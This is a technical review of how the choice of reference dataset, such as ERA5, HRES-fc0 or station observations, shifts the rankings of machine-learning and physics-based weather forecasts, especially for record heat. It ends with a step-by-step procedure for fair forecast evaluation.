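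An invented example shows how much harm shared errors can do. The event happened in every case, and the reference again misses 30% of the cases. Model A always gives a probability of 70%. Model B gives 80% in six cases out of ten and 40% in the other four. B tends to go wrong where the reference does, as the reference misses 10% of the events that B gave 80% and 60% of those that B gave 40%.

| Average score when the event happened | Model A | Model B |
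|---|---|---|
| Brier score against the truth | 0.090 | 0.168 |
| Brier score against the reference | 0.210 | 0.156 |
| Corrected score, same error rates for every forecast | 0.090 | 0.027 |
| Corrected score, separate rates for each forecast probability | 0.090 | 0.168 |

A is better, but B scores better against the reference, and the ordinary correction slightly widens B's lead. The correction overrates B because it assumes that the reference missed 30% of the events to which B gave an 80% probability, when the reference missed only 10% of them.

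Ramon and colleagues deal with this by letting the error rates depend on the forecast, as in the last row of the table. The only change to the formula is that r0 and r1 become r0(f) and r1(f). *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* applies the method to record heat. It sorts the forecast probabilities into ten equal ranges and counts the reference's errors within each. Like Ramon and colleagues, it pools all grid cells to get enough cases.

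This removes the need for independence, but the corrected score, though still right on average, is no longer proper. The correction now depends on the forecaster's stated probability, so stating the true probability no longer guarantees the best expected score. The evaluator also needs separate error rates for each model, since a model trained on the reference shares more of its errors than one that was not. Those rates are harder to estimate because each range contains fewer cases. In the ranges where the reference misses most events, D can be close to zero, and the record-heat researchers treat results with D below 0.05 as only a rough diagnostic.

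The method also becomes circular if the evaluator estimates the rates from the same cases that are scored. Within each range of probabilities, the corrected scores then add up to the scores the forecasts would get against the better dataset, apart from small differences caused by grouping the probabilities. The correction therefore adds no evidence of its own about which model is better. It can add evidence only if the evaluator estimates the rates from one set of cases and applies them to another, and if the reference makes the same kinds of errors, related to the forecasts in the same way, in both sets.

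## Record-breaking heat in 2022 under three references

A temperature either sets a record or doesn't, so a small difference between references can change whether a record is counted. Researchers disagree about whether machine-learning models can forecast record heat, and much of their disagreement depends on which reference they use.

### The claim that physics-based models forecast records better

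*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on weather outside the range of the AI models' training data. The heat record for each grid cell and calendar month was the highest ERA5 temperature from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, ERA5 temperatures over land outside Antarctica exceeded these records 162,751 times, counting each grid cell and time separately.

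Over all days, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had a smaller RMSE at nearly all lead times. The machine-learning models forecast too few heat records and underestimated their intensity. The models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models cannot extrapolate well beyond their training data. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang compares the limit to "an implicit ceiling". Engelke, also on the team, told the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (2026) that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable". Messori and colleagues, who reviewed only journal articles, also found that physics-based models are still better at forecasting records.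 However, only a few of the 73 studies they reviewed tested forecasts of records, and nearly all of those used models that issue a single forecast.

In their main test, Zhang and colleagues followed the usual convention of scoring the machine-learning models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0. As a check, they also scored HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against HRES-fc0, using the records found in that dataset. HRES did best again, even though Google DeepMind had fine-tuned the operational GraphCast on HRES-fc0 data from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year. But HRES-fc0 is HRES's own analysis, and the researchers did not score HRES against ERA5 or weather stations in either test.

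### A forecast of the average against a single run

This comparison is open to an objection whichever reference is used. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argue that HRES and a model like GraphCast issue different kinds of forecast. A network trained on squared error forecasts the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES computes one of them.

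Suppose that, given everything known today, the temperature in three days follows a bell curve with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. A model that forecasts the average should predict 38 °C. If the local record is 40 °C, there is a 16% chance of breaking it, but the model's forecast stays below the record. Even without other errors, such a model therefore forecasts too few records.

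It also makes the forecasts look too mild. If μ is the forecast average, Z the outcome and u the threshold, then on the days when the threshold falls the average error is

E[μ − Z | Z > u] = μ − E[Z | Z > u]

which is always negative, because leaving out the lower outcomes raises the average of the rest. In the example, the days above 40 °C average 41.1 °C, so a perfect forecast of the mean appears 3.1 °C too cold. The days above 42 °C average 42.7 °C, and the same forecast appears 4.7 °C too cold. Errors that grow with the record margin are therefore no proof of a ceiling.

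However, this argument does not explain why HRES did better on the records. If HRES were a random draw from the same bell curve, it too would average 38 °C on the days above 40 °C, because the outcome can't be known three days ahead. Its RMSE on those days would be 3.8 °C, compared with 3.2 °C for the forecast of the mean. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as better information, a warm bias, or errors shared with its reference.

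Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, tested how much information each forecast contained. They turned each forecast into a probability distribution with the recalibration method of Gneiting and colleagues, and scored only the part beyond an extreme threshold. GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than HRES for most variables and thresholds in 2020, including record levels. Results were broadly the same on ERA5 and the IFS analysis, although the method ignores steady offsets. It also recalibrates forecasts on the same cases it scores, so a weather service could not count on the full gain in practice.

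### The 2020 test repeated on both references

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated the test of single forecasts for 2020 and varied the reference in two roles. One dataset determines which cases count as records, and the same or another dataset supplies the temperatures used to calculate the errors. The record levels always come from ERA5 for 1979 to 2019. The table gives the RMSE in °C of two-day forecasts for heat records over land, on a 1.5° grid.

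| | Records in ERA5, errors against ERA5 | Records in ERA5, errors against HRES-fc0 | Records in HRES-fc0, errors against ERA5 | Records in HRES-fc0, errors against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.66 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.27 | 1.80 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.32 | 1.85 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.33 | 1.90 |

For the records in ERA5, HRES's error is 60% larger than GraphCast's when both are measured against ERA5, but GraphCast's is 60% larger when both are measured against HRES-fc0. All three machine-learning models have smaller errors than HRES whenever the reference temperatures come from ERA5, and larger errors whenever they come from HRES-fc0. The usual convention compares an error of 1.42 for GraphCast with 0.87 for HRES, which makes HRES look far better.

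HRES's error of 0.87 °C is lower than its error over all land cases, 0.96 °C, which is odd for a set of extreme events. The likely reason is how the cases were selected. Choosing cases in which ERA5 broke a record tends to pick moments when ERA5 ran warm, and HRES-fc0 was often less extreme at those moments. HRES therefore had to match a milder temperature than GraphCast did. Zhang and colleagues noticed this pattern in their own data, where each analysis is more intense on the records it identifies itself.

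The order also reverses without selection, so selection does not fully explain the reversal. Over all land cases, GraphCast's error is 0.98 °C against ERA5 and 1.36 °C against HRES-fc0. The change of reference adds almost as much squared error as two days of forecasting. Van Velthoven and colleagues also compared the models on the 1,716 cases in which both forecast a heat record, whether or not one occurred. GraphCast had the lower error against ERA5 (1.07 °C versus 1.31 °C for HRES), and HRES had the lower error against HRES-fc0 (0.90 °C versus 1.09 °C for GraphCast).

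For wind, by contrast, HRES had the smallest error on observed records under all four combinations of references, so its lead does not come from the choice of analysis. The lead does depend on how the cases are chosen. In cases where GraphCast and HRES both forecast a wind record, GraphCast was more accurate against ERA5, and the two were nearly tied against HRES-fc0.

### Two machine-learning ensembles against ECMWF's

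Comparing ensembles avoids the dispute about averages, since every system issues probabilities. Wessel and colleagues compared the ECMWF ensemble with two machine-learning ensembles from Google, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast. They used forecasts of 2-metre temperature over land for 2022 on a 0.25° grid, started at 00 UTC, with lead times of 12 to 120 hours. All three systems started from ECMWF's operational analyses, and Google had fine-tuned both of its models on HRES-fc0.

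In this study, a record is a temperature above the highest ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell, month and hour of the day. Because the hour must match, an unusually warm night can also set a record.

When verified against HRES-fc0, the machine-learning ensembles clearly outperformed the ECMWF ensemble. At 72 hours, WeatherNext 2's CRPS was 25% lower and WeatherGen's was 17% lower. Their Brier scores for the probability of a record were 24% and 21% better, respectively. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the records exceeded every member of the ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. In the heatwave of July 19, 2022, the temperature in London exceeded every ECMWF member even in the forecast made 12 hours ahead, while the machine-learning ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the value that occurred.

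In the same study, HRES was above the mean of the ECMWF ensemble in more than 80% of these records, whereas a random draw would be above it in about half. HRES and HRES-fc0 evidently share something that the ensemble lacks. One candidate is their finer grid, since the ensemble still ran on a coarser one in 2022.

### How far the references disagree about records

Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record cases over land in 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 were in both. These shared cases make up 29% of those that were records in at least one dataset.

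| | Share of ERA5's events also in HRES-fc0 | Share of HRES-fc0's events also in ERA5 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperatures above the 90th percentile | 65% | 75% |
| Records | 51% | 40% |

Many of the unmatched records fall on similar days or in neighbouring grid cells, so the two datasets often show the same heatwave with different edges. Some of the disagreement may come from Antarctica, where there are few observations. Wessel and colleagues have 351,848 land cells, while Zhang and colleagues, who use the same definition of land but exclude Antarctica, have 244,450. Polar cells add many cases to a count but have little effect on the scores, which are weighted by cell area.

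Agreement gets worse for rarer events partly because both datasets are compared with thresholds from ERA5. If one dataset is slightly warmer than the other, it exceeds every threshold more often, and the proportional increase is larger for more extreme thresholds. For a normal distribution, an offset of 0.3 standard deviations multiplies the number of exceedances by 1.6 at the 90th percentile and by 2.6 at three standard deviations above the mean. The HRES-fc0 archive is too short to supply its own records, so an HRES-fc0 "record" is a value above the historical maximum in ERA5.

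The datasets differ most over mountains, because HRES-fc0 comes from a grid of about 9 km and ERA5 from one of about 31 km. (The study's main text swaps these two figures, but its appendix has them right.) Suppose ERA5's smoothed terrain puts a valley floor 400 m too high and the finer grid has the correct height. Temperature typically falls 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, so HRES-fc0 will be about 2.6 °C warmer there all year. If the ERA5 record for July is 30 °C and ERA5 reaches 28.5 °C on a hot day, HRES-fc0 reaches 31.1 °C, which counts as a record. On a nearby ridge that ERA5 places too low, HRES-fc0 is always colder and hardly ever breaks a record. The map of records is therefore spotty, with many extra HRES-fc0 records in mountains and along coasts.

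ERA5 and HRES-fc0 are also offset from each other over larger regions. In the maps by Wessel and colleagues, HRES-fc0 is cooler than ERA5 in much of the tropics and in South and East Asia, but warmer in some Arctic and northern mid-latitude regions. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that such offsets matter most where the hottest temperature of the month varies little from year to year, as in the tropics. The heatwaves in India and Pakistan in March 2022 and in the Yangtze basin that summer are clear in ERA5 but weak in HRES-fc0.

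### The rankings at 72 and 84 hours

Because all forecasts start at 00 UTC, those for 72 hours ahead describe midnight UTC, when it is night over most of the world's land. Those for 84 hours ahead describe noon UTC, when it is mostly day. Wessel and colleagues compared the Brier scores for records at both lead times:

| Reference | 72 hours | 84 hours |
|---|---|---|
| HRES-fc0 | Both machine-learning ensembles clearly better than ECMWF's, by 21% and 24% | Both clearly better |
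| ERA5 | ECMWF ensemble better | Both machine-learning ensembles better, but by less than on HRES-fc0 |
| 5,778 stations | WeatherNext 2 better by 10%, WeatherGen by 7% | WeatherNext 2 better by 19%, WeatherGen by 16% |

Changing the reference from HRES-fc0 to ERA5 therefore reverses the ranking at 72 hours but not at 84. The machine-learning models' lead on HRES-fc0 is generally smaller at night, so a smaller change in scores can reverse it. Rankings on other measures did not reverse. With ERA5 as the reference, both models still missed fewer records than the ECMWF ensemble, although the number of missed records is not a proper score and a system can reduce it by forecasting too much heat.

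Most of the models' losses on ERA5 came from records that only HRES-fc0 contains. Suppose WeatherNext 2 gives such a record a probability of 60% and the ECMWF ensemble gives it 20%. Against HRES-fc0 the event happened, so WeatherNext 2 has a Brier score of 0.16 and the ECMWF ensemble 0.64. Against ERA5 it did not happen, and the scores are 0.36 and 0.04, so WeatherNext 2 goes from 0.48 better to 0.32 worse. On the map, the operational machine-learning models lose most of their advantage over mountain ranges when ERA5 replaces HRES-fc0, because they had learned to predict warm valleys that appear on the finer grid but not in ERA5.

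Google DeepMind trained the non-operational version of GenCast on ERA5 alone and started its forecasts from ERA5. When Wessel and colleagues compared it with the 2020 version of the ECMWF ensemble, GenCast was clearly better on ERA5 for every score of extremes, including records. On HRES-fc0, however, it was the worst of all the models. On each analysis, then, the machine-learning model that beats the ECMWF ensemble is one that learned from that analysis.

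Wessel and colleagues consider HRES-fc0 the more reliable reference for 2022 because ECMWF made it with a newer version of the IFS, more observations and a finer grid. The station results support this view. They took each station's record from its own readings for 1979 to 2017, which avoids comparing one dataset with records from another. Neither machine-learning model had trained directly on these readings. However, ECMWF had used them in both analyses, and the usual cautions about station locations apply.

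The station margins at 72 hours are less than half as large as those on HRES-fc0. The models' fine-tuning on HRES-fc0 may have inflated the margins there, but the mismatch between a grid cell and a point would also shrink the station margins. That mismatch is large here. Even for the machine-learning ensembles, 50% to 52% of station records were above every member, compared with 62% to 63% for the ECMWF ensemble. These shares are far higher than on HRES-fc0, and some of the records must have come from local conditions that no model on a 0.25° grid could represent.

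### Correcting the ECMWF ensemble to one reference or the other

The study also includes a version of the ECMWF ensemble with a simple statistical correction. For every grid cell and lead time, Wessel and colleagues fitted a bell curve of this form to forecasts from 2018 and 2019:

corrected mean = a + b × (ensemble mean) + seasonal term

corrected variance = c + d × (ensemble variance)

The seasonal term adds two coefficients, so the correction has six numbers per cell and lead time. They fitted it once to HRES-fc0 and once to ERA5. Scored against HRES-fc0, the version corrected to HRES-fc0 had a CRPS 14% lower than the raw ensemble's at 72 hours, slightly worse than WeatherGen and much worse than WeatherNext 2. Scored against ERA5, the version corrected to ERA5 beat both machine-learning models on overall CRPS, while the version corrected to HRES-fc0 was no better than the raw ensemble.

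Both versions of the ensemble use the same physics-based forecasts. Correcting them with six numbers that describe how ECMWF's forecasts differ from ERA5 was enough to move the ensemble from behind both machine-learning models to ahead of them. The ERA5 scores in this comparison therefore depend heavily on how well a forecast has been fitted to ERA5.

Correcting only one system would also make a comparison unfair. Wang, Zhang and Hou (2026), in *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records*, corrected both the ECMWF ensemble and WeatherNext 2 to ERA5. They used forecasts of daily maximum temperature over land in 2022, on a 1.5° grid, one to seven days ahead. For each start date, they refitted the correction using the preceding 60 days of forecasts.

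| | ECMWF ensemble, raw | ECMWF ensemble, corrected | WeatherNext 2, raw | WeatherNext 2, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS (°C) | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Brier score for records (× 10,000) | 28.2 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 23.8 |
| Records forecast for each one that occurred | 1.09 | 2.81 | 0.37 | 1.97 |

WeatherNext 2's lead over the ECMWF ensemble in CRPS grew from 6% to 16% after both systems were fitted to the reference. WeatherNext 2 seems to contain more information about the weather, and the offset between the two analyses hides some of that information when forecasts are scored against ERA5.

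The same correction worsened the forecasts of records. WeatherNext 2 went from forecasting about a third of the records that occurred to forecasting twice as many as occurred, and the ECMWF ensemble's Brier score for records got worse. A fit that improves forecasts of ordinary days can still put too much probability in the tail. Wessel and colleagues also found this, with their corrected ECMWF ensemble forecasting about 1.4 records for each one that occurred in HRES-fc0.

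### Scores corrected for errors in the reference

Wessel and colleagues also applied Ferro's corrected Brier score, in the form that lets the error rates depend on the forecast probability. They scored the forecasts against HRES-fc0 with ERA5 as the truth, then swapped the two datasets. Before the correction, the machine-learning models scored better at 72 hours against HRES-fc0. Against ERA5, the uncorrected scores were nearly equal at moderate thresholds, and the ECMWF ensemble scored better at the highest ones. After the correction, the machine-learning models were ahead whichever dataset was treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues take this as strong support for their conclusion.

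The corrected scores are weaker support than they look, because the correction used error rates counted from the 2022 forecasts themselves. Such a correction should roughly reproduce the plain scores against whichever dataset is treated as the truth. With ERA5 as the truth, the corrected scores should therefore have favoured the ECMWF ensemble for the rarest events, as the plain ERA5 scores did.

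The difference probably comes from approximations in the method. Most forecasts of a record fall in the lowest of the ten probability ranges, where a 0% forecast gets the same error rates as a 9% forecast. Wessel and colleagues also pooled the rates over lead times, which mixes night and day, even though the ranking on ERA5 differs between the two. The station scores are better evidence that the machine-learning models forecast record heat well, because they don't depend on these approximations.

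### The same switch with four machine-learning ensembles

Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar test for 2022 on a coarser 1.5° grid, with forecasts of two to ten days over land outside Antarctica. Besides WeatherNext 2, they included three ensembles that learned only from ERA5 and started from it: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. On ERA5, all four had a better CRPS for temperature than the ECMWF ensemble. On HRES-fc0, three of them fell far behind at 48 hours:

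| | Training and starting data | CRPS relative to the ECMWF ensemble, on ERA5 | CRPS relative to the ECMWF ensemble, on HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArchesWeatherGen | ERA5 | Better | 58% worse |
| U-Cast | ERA5 | Better | 43% worse |
| GenCast-mini | ERA5 | Better | 61% worse |
| WeatherNext 2 | ERA5, then HRES-fc0 | Better | 31% better |

All five systems issue probabilities, so the difference between an average and a single run can't explain this reversal. The split exactly matches the data used to train and start the models. The four models also differ in design and in the years they learned from, and the test does not isolate the effect of the analysis. Still, it is hard to see what else would make three models lose so much when only the reference changes.

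For heat records, Van Velthoven and colleagues used a version of the CRPS that adds up the Brier scores only for thresholds above the record. On ERA5, all four models beat the ECMWF ensemble at every lead time, by 18% to 34% at 48 hours. On HRES-fc0, the three ERA5-based models generally lost to it at the record level. WeatherNext 2's lead on ERA5 seems to contradict Wessel and colleagues, who found the ECMWF ensemble ahead of it at 72 hours in the same year and on the same reference.

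The definition of a record probably accounts for the difference. Averaging over valleys and ridges in a 1.5° cell removes most of the details that WeatherNext 2 learned from HRES-fc0 and that count as false alarms against ERA5. Consistent with this, HRES-fc0 had 28% more heat records over land than ERA5 on the 0.25° grid but 31% fewer on the 1.5° grid (3,514 against 5,129). Van Velthoven and colleagues also did not match records to the hour of the day, which gave less weight to warm nights, when WeatherNext 2 lost on ERA5. Wang, Zhang and Hou, who used the coarse grid and the daily maximum, likewise found WeatherNext 2 ahead on ERA5.

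Van Velthoven and colleagues then raised the threshold further above the old record, in steps of the local year-to-year variation in the month's hottest temperature. Against ERA5, the machine-learning models' lead over the ECMWF ensemble grew with each step. Against HRES-fc0, the ERA5-based models mostly moved from behind the ensemble to ahead of it. This seems at first to contradict the idea that machine-learning forecasts have a ceiling.

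However, false alarms by the ECMWF ensemble account for much of the machine-learning models' growing lead. At 48 hours, the ensemble forecast heat two standard deviations beyond the record about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5. Most of the machine-learning models' gain at that level came from cases in which no such heat occurred. The record levels and the measure of variation both come from ERA5, so the ECMWF ensemble may also score worse because its climate differs from ERA5's. There is little evidence about the most extreme heat itself, because only 28 cases in ERA5 and 21 in HRES-fc0 went that far beyond the record, and some of these are neighbouring cells in the same heatwave.

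## How to choose, control and report the reference

The choice of reference can determine which model ranks first, as the results for record heat show, and every available reference has errors. Weather centres, benchmark designers and reviewers suggest different ways to deal with this, and some of their advice conflicts.

### Four kinds of reference

An evaluator can score each model against its own analysis, score all models against one common analysis, use only weather station observations, or use analyses from several centres.

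| Reference | Protects against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's own analysis | Penalising a model at hour zero because it started from a different analysis | Rewards shared errors and smooth analyses |
| One common analysis | Differences in how hard the references are to predict | Favours models that learned from it or started from it |
| Stations only | Most of the errors that forecasts share with analyses | Few readings in many regions, and noise from comparing a point with a grid cell |
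| Analyses from several centres | Dependence on one centre's errors | Errors common to all the centres remain |

Scoring each model against its own analysis, the WMO's rule for weather centres, suits a centre monitoring one system over time. It is less suitable for ranking different systems, so Gupta and colleagues recommend a common reference. Gneiting and colleagues consider a comparison cleanest when every model also starts from the analysis used as the reference. If that is ECMWF's analysis, though, the IFS may still have an advantage in the first days from being scored against its own analysis.

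Messori and colleagues recommend identical starting data and a reference independent of all the models, such as station readings. They cite a Californian study in which machine-learning models only matched the global physics-based models for 10-metre wind at stations, and did clearly worse than a regional one. Bröcker and colleagues also want benchmarks to include real observations, but warn that interpreting them takes expertise. This requirement is a drawback, since benchmarks are partly meant to let people without a background in meteorology take part.

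The largest current test of the several-centre option is the Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project (WP-MIP), which the WMO supports. In *WP-MIP*, McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) describe 10-day forecasts from 11 institutions, with 122 start dates spread over 2024. They score each forecast separately against analyses from Canada, ECMWF, the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia, and weight the five equally.

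The earlier example of models A and B shows how this helps. Their error variances are 2.0 and 2.4, each analysis has an error variance of 1.0, and B's errors have a covariance of 0.6 with those of one analysis. Against that analysis alone, B has the better score, 2.2 to A's 3.0. Over five analyses, the covariance lowers B's score by 1.2 against only one of them, so B's average is 3.4 − 1.2/5 = 3.16 and A, with 3.0, ranks first again.

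This works only if the other four analyses don't share the error. Weather centres use many of the same satellites and stations, so some errors probably appear in all five analyses. The benefit is also uneven, because only some of the 11 institutions have an analysis in the pool. An evaluator could remove it by leaving out any analysis that a contestant started from, trained on or helped to produce.

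Another option is to average the five analyses into a single field and score against that. For mean squared error, this gives the same ranking as scoring against each analysis separately. If f is the forecast, aᵢ one of the analyses and ā their average, then

mean of (f − aᵢ)² = (f − ā)² + mean of (aᵢ − ā)²

The last term doesn't contain the forecast, so it adds the same amount to every model's score. With the CRPS of an ensemble, the added amount may differ between models. The averaged field is smoother than any single analysis, and a smooth reference favours ensembles with too little spread.

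At long lead times, one reference is often enough. Boer, Sospedra-Alfonso and colleagues explain in *Verification Data and the Skill of Decadal Predictions* that evaluators usually accept a single dataset because forecast errors quickly become large compared with the uncertainty in the data. They nevertheless compared eleven reanalyses and station-based datasets of annual surface temperature. The argument for a single dataset is weakest in the first days of a forecast, when errors are small, and for steady offsets, which do not fade with lead time.

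### What current comparisons use

The AI Weather Quest, ECMWF's real-time competition for forecasts three and four weeks ahead, uses ERA5-T as the reference for all entrants, according to *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026). ERA5-T is the preliminary version of ERA5 that ECMWF releases within days. Entrants forecast temperature, sea-level pressure and rain by giving a probability for each of five ranges, or quintiles, that are equally likely in the long-term climate.

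The competition uses the ranked probability skill score. At each of the four boundaries between ranges, the evaluator takes the forecast probability of being below the boundary, subtracts 1 if the outcome was below it, and squares the result. The sum of the four squares is the ranked probability score. Suppose a forecast gives the five ranges 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, and the week turns out to be in the warmest range. The score is 0.01 + 0.0625 + 0.2025 + 0.49 = 0.765, whereas a forecast of 20% for every range would have scored 1.20. The skill score is 1 − 0.765/1.20 = 0.36.

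Because the forecasts are made in real time, no entrant can have trained on the test weather. The ranges also let entrants deal with steady offsets from ERA5. *S2S-JEPA* (2026) compares a machine-learning model with ECMWF's ensemble outside the competition. It sets each system's boundaries from that system's own forecasts for the previous 20 years, and sets the boundaries for the outcomes from ERA5. Suppose the warmest fifth of weeks begins at 22 °C in ERA5 and at 23 °C in a model that runs 1 °C too warm. A forecast of 22.5 °C from that model then correctly counts as below the warmest range.

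ECMWF produces the reference and also competes, with a model described in *AIFS-SUBS* (2026). Messori and colleagues report that the 2025 winner, a hybrid system that statistically corrected forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based model and from AIFS, came first for every variable and lead time. Some of its advantage may come from fitting the forecasts more closely to ERA5, which would not necessarily help someone who needs a forecast for a particular place.

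ECMWF's scorecards for upgrades to its own models verify each version against its own analysis and against observations, as in its 2026 comparison of two AIFS versions. ECMWF's annual evaluation has separate sections for its own scores, the WMO comparison with other centres, and machine-learning forecasts. A reader who sees a single chart can easily lose track of the reference. In ECMWF's Newsletter 187, for example, the caption of a chart comparing the physics-based and machine-learning ensembles gives the score, variable, region and period, but not the reference.

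WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* presents the joint comparison as groundwork for future verification standards and stresses that training and test data must not overlap. In *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting*, Dueben, Bauer and colleagues (2026) call for agreement on reference datasets. They also expect the risk of overfitting to grow as developers rely more on evaluation to build models, because a model may do well on everything developers test and poorly on the rest. A shared standard is therefore safer if evaluators also use a second reference that developers didn't tune for.

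### Potential CRPS

Changing the score can remove some of the reference's effect. Gneiting and colleagues' recalibrated score, the potential CRPS, is designed for models that issue a single value. For each model and grid point, it turns every forecast into a probability distribution, using the reference values that followed similar forecasts, and then calculates the CRPS. The method chooses the distributions with the lowest average CRPS, with the only constraint that a higher forecast may not lead to a lower distribution.

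For example, if forecasts of 10, 12, 14 and 16 °C are followed by reference values of 11, 15, 13 and 17 °C, the middle two are in the wrong order. The method pools them, replacing each with a distribution that gives equal chances to 13 and 15 °C. The forecasts of 10 and 16 °C become 11 and 17 °C with certainty. The pooled cases each have a CRPS of 0.5 °C and the others have 0, so the potential CRPS is the mean, 0.25 °C.

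The potential CRPS removes constant offsets in either the model or the reference. Adding 3 °C to every forecast would not change the score, because the order of the forecasts stays the same. Adding 1 °C to every reference value would not change it either, because the fitted distributions would also move by 1 °C. The potential CRPS also corrects forecasts that vary too little, as long as they still rank the days correctly.

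However, it cannot remove random errors that the forecast shares with the reference. If forecasts and reference values follow bell curves and there are many cases, the potential CRPS is approximately

s × √(1 − ρ²) / √π

where s is the standard deviation of the reference values and ρ is their correlation with the forecasts. Shared errors raise this correlation and so improve the score.

The table applies the formula to two earlier examples, assuming the true temperature has a standard deviation of 5 °C. In the first, the reference is 1 °C too warm and model B shares the offset. In the second, the reference has random errors and model B shares some of them.

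| | A, against the truth | B, against the truth | A, against the reference | B, against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared offset: RMSE (°C) | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| Shared offset: potential CRPS (°C) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Shared random errors: RMSE (°C) | 1.41 | 1.55 | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Shared random errors: potential CRPS (°C) | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

With a shared offset, the potential CRPS removes B's false lead, but it also doesn't penalize B's real warm bias of 1 °C. With shared random errors, B still ranks ahead when verified against the reference and behind when verified against the truth, as it does on RMSE.

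The method only partly removes offsets that vary. If a reference is too warm at noon and accurate at midnight, a forecast of 15 °C needs a different correction at each time, but the method applies the same one.

The potential CRPS measures how informative a forecast could be after correction. Gneiting and colleagues found that the potential CRPS of HRES was close to the actual CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble. They recommend hundreds to a few thousand cases for each fit, so the method is unsuitable for a six-week test.

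Biegert and colleagues extended the method to extremes in 2026. Their weighted version counts only thresholds beyond a chosen level, such as the 99th percentile of past ERA5 values. It includes days on which nothing extreme happened, so a model can't gain by forecasting extremes too often. The models' ranking changed little as the level rose, and GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable and lead time tested.

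Results were broadly the same against ERA5 and the IFS analysis, but the two tests differed in more than the reference. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather started from ERA5 in the first test and from the IFS analysis in the second, and FuXi took part only in the first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference. Still, the agreement makes it less likely that GraphCast's lead came from ERA5 alone, because in the second test HRES started from the same data as GraphCast and was verified against its own analysis.

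In related work on forecasts for 2022, Biegert and colleagues started HRES and three machine-learning models from the same analysis and scored them all against it. On the weighted score for records, HRES was best at short lead times but not consistently better at longer ones. The own-analysis advantage could explain some of the early lead, and weighting the score can't remove that advantage. Biegert and colleagues state that their evaluation doesn't account for errors in the reference, and suggest work along the lines of Ferro's corrected scores.

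### A procedure for the evaluator

No reference or score solves the whole problem, so the safest approach is to combine several of these measures.

1. Choose one reference for all models in the headline comparison, before looking at any scores. If each model has its own reference, the scores also include differences between the references. Choosing in advance prevents the evaluator from picking the reference that favours a preferred model.

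2. Prefer a reference that no contestant learned from or started from, and test on dates outside every training period. Independent errors only blur a ranking, so a slightly less accurate reference can be the better choice if there are enough cases. It must still be reasonable for the variable and region.

3. Add at least one set of observations, such as stations for temperature, or radar and gauges for rain. Analyses from different centres have errors in common, and observations offer a way to detect them. Average the stations by region before averaging over the globe, so that Europe and North America don't dominate, and keep separate scores for stations that a model trained on.

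4. Put all forecasts and references on one grid by the same route, directly from their original grids, because an extra conversion can change a score. Check that each field's average is the same before and after conversion. For extremes, repeat the test on a finer or coarser grid, because the number of records depends on the grid.

5. Start all models at the same time from data with the same look-ahead. If a model needs ERA5, use the schedule that Google DeepMind chose for GraphCast, with starts at 06 and 18 UTC and lead times in multiples of 12 hours. Where possible, also run every model from one common analysis. In WP-MIP, all the physics-based models from other centres improved when they started from ECMWF's analysis, and the German model's temperature errors at 500 hPa became indistinguishable from those of ECMWF's model.

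6. Test the differences between paired scores. Both models face the same weather and the same reference errors, so much of the noise cancels. Suppose each model's daily CRPS has a standard deviation of 0.20 °C and the two scores have a correlation of 0.9. The daily difference then has a standard deviation of only 0.09 °C, compared with 0.28 °C if the scores were unrelated. Over 100 independent days, an average difference of 0.03 °C is more than three standard errors in the paired test, but only about one in the unpaired test.

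7. Publish each model's training data, starting data and reference in one table. Readers can then see which models had an advantage on which reference.

8. State whether the ranking holds across the references. If it doesn't, say which model led on which reference.

Starting all models from the same analysis can favour some of them. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues found that the Canadian and US machine-learning models improved between days three and seven when they started from ECMWF's analysis. Both models were trained on ERA5 and ECMWF analyses, so the gain may come from a more accurate starting field or from one closer to their training data. A planned run of a German model trained on neither dataset should help separate the two explanations. Until then, evaluators should report results with both common and separate initial conditions.

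Consecutive forecasts are not independent, so the significance test must also allow for that. Gneiting and colleagues had two forecasts a day, and at a lead time of k days they grouped the score differences into blocks of 2k forecasts. They gave each block a random plus or minus sign, recalculated the average difference, and repeated this 1,000 times. If the real difference is larger than nearly all of the recalculated ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. WP-MIP reduces the problem by starting forecasts three days apart.

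A statistically significant difference between two models can still come from the choice of reference. If one model shares errors with the reference, its advantage recurs every day, so adding more days only makes the difference look more certain. The significance test therefore has to be repeated for each reference.

### A sample report for two invented models

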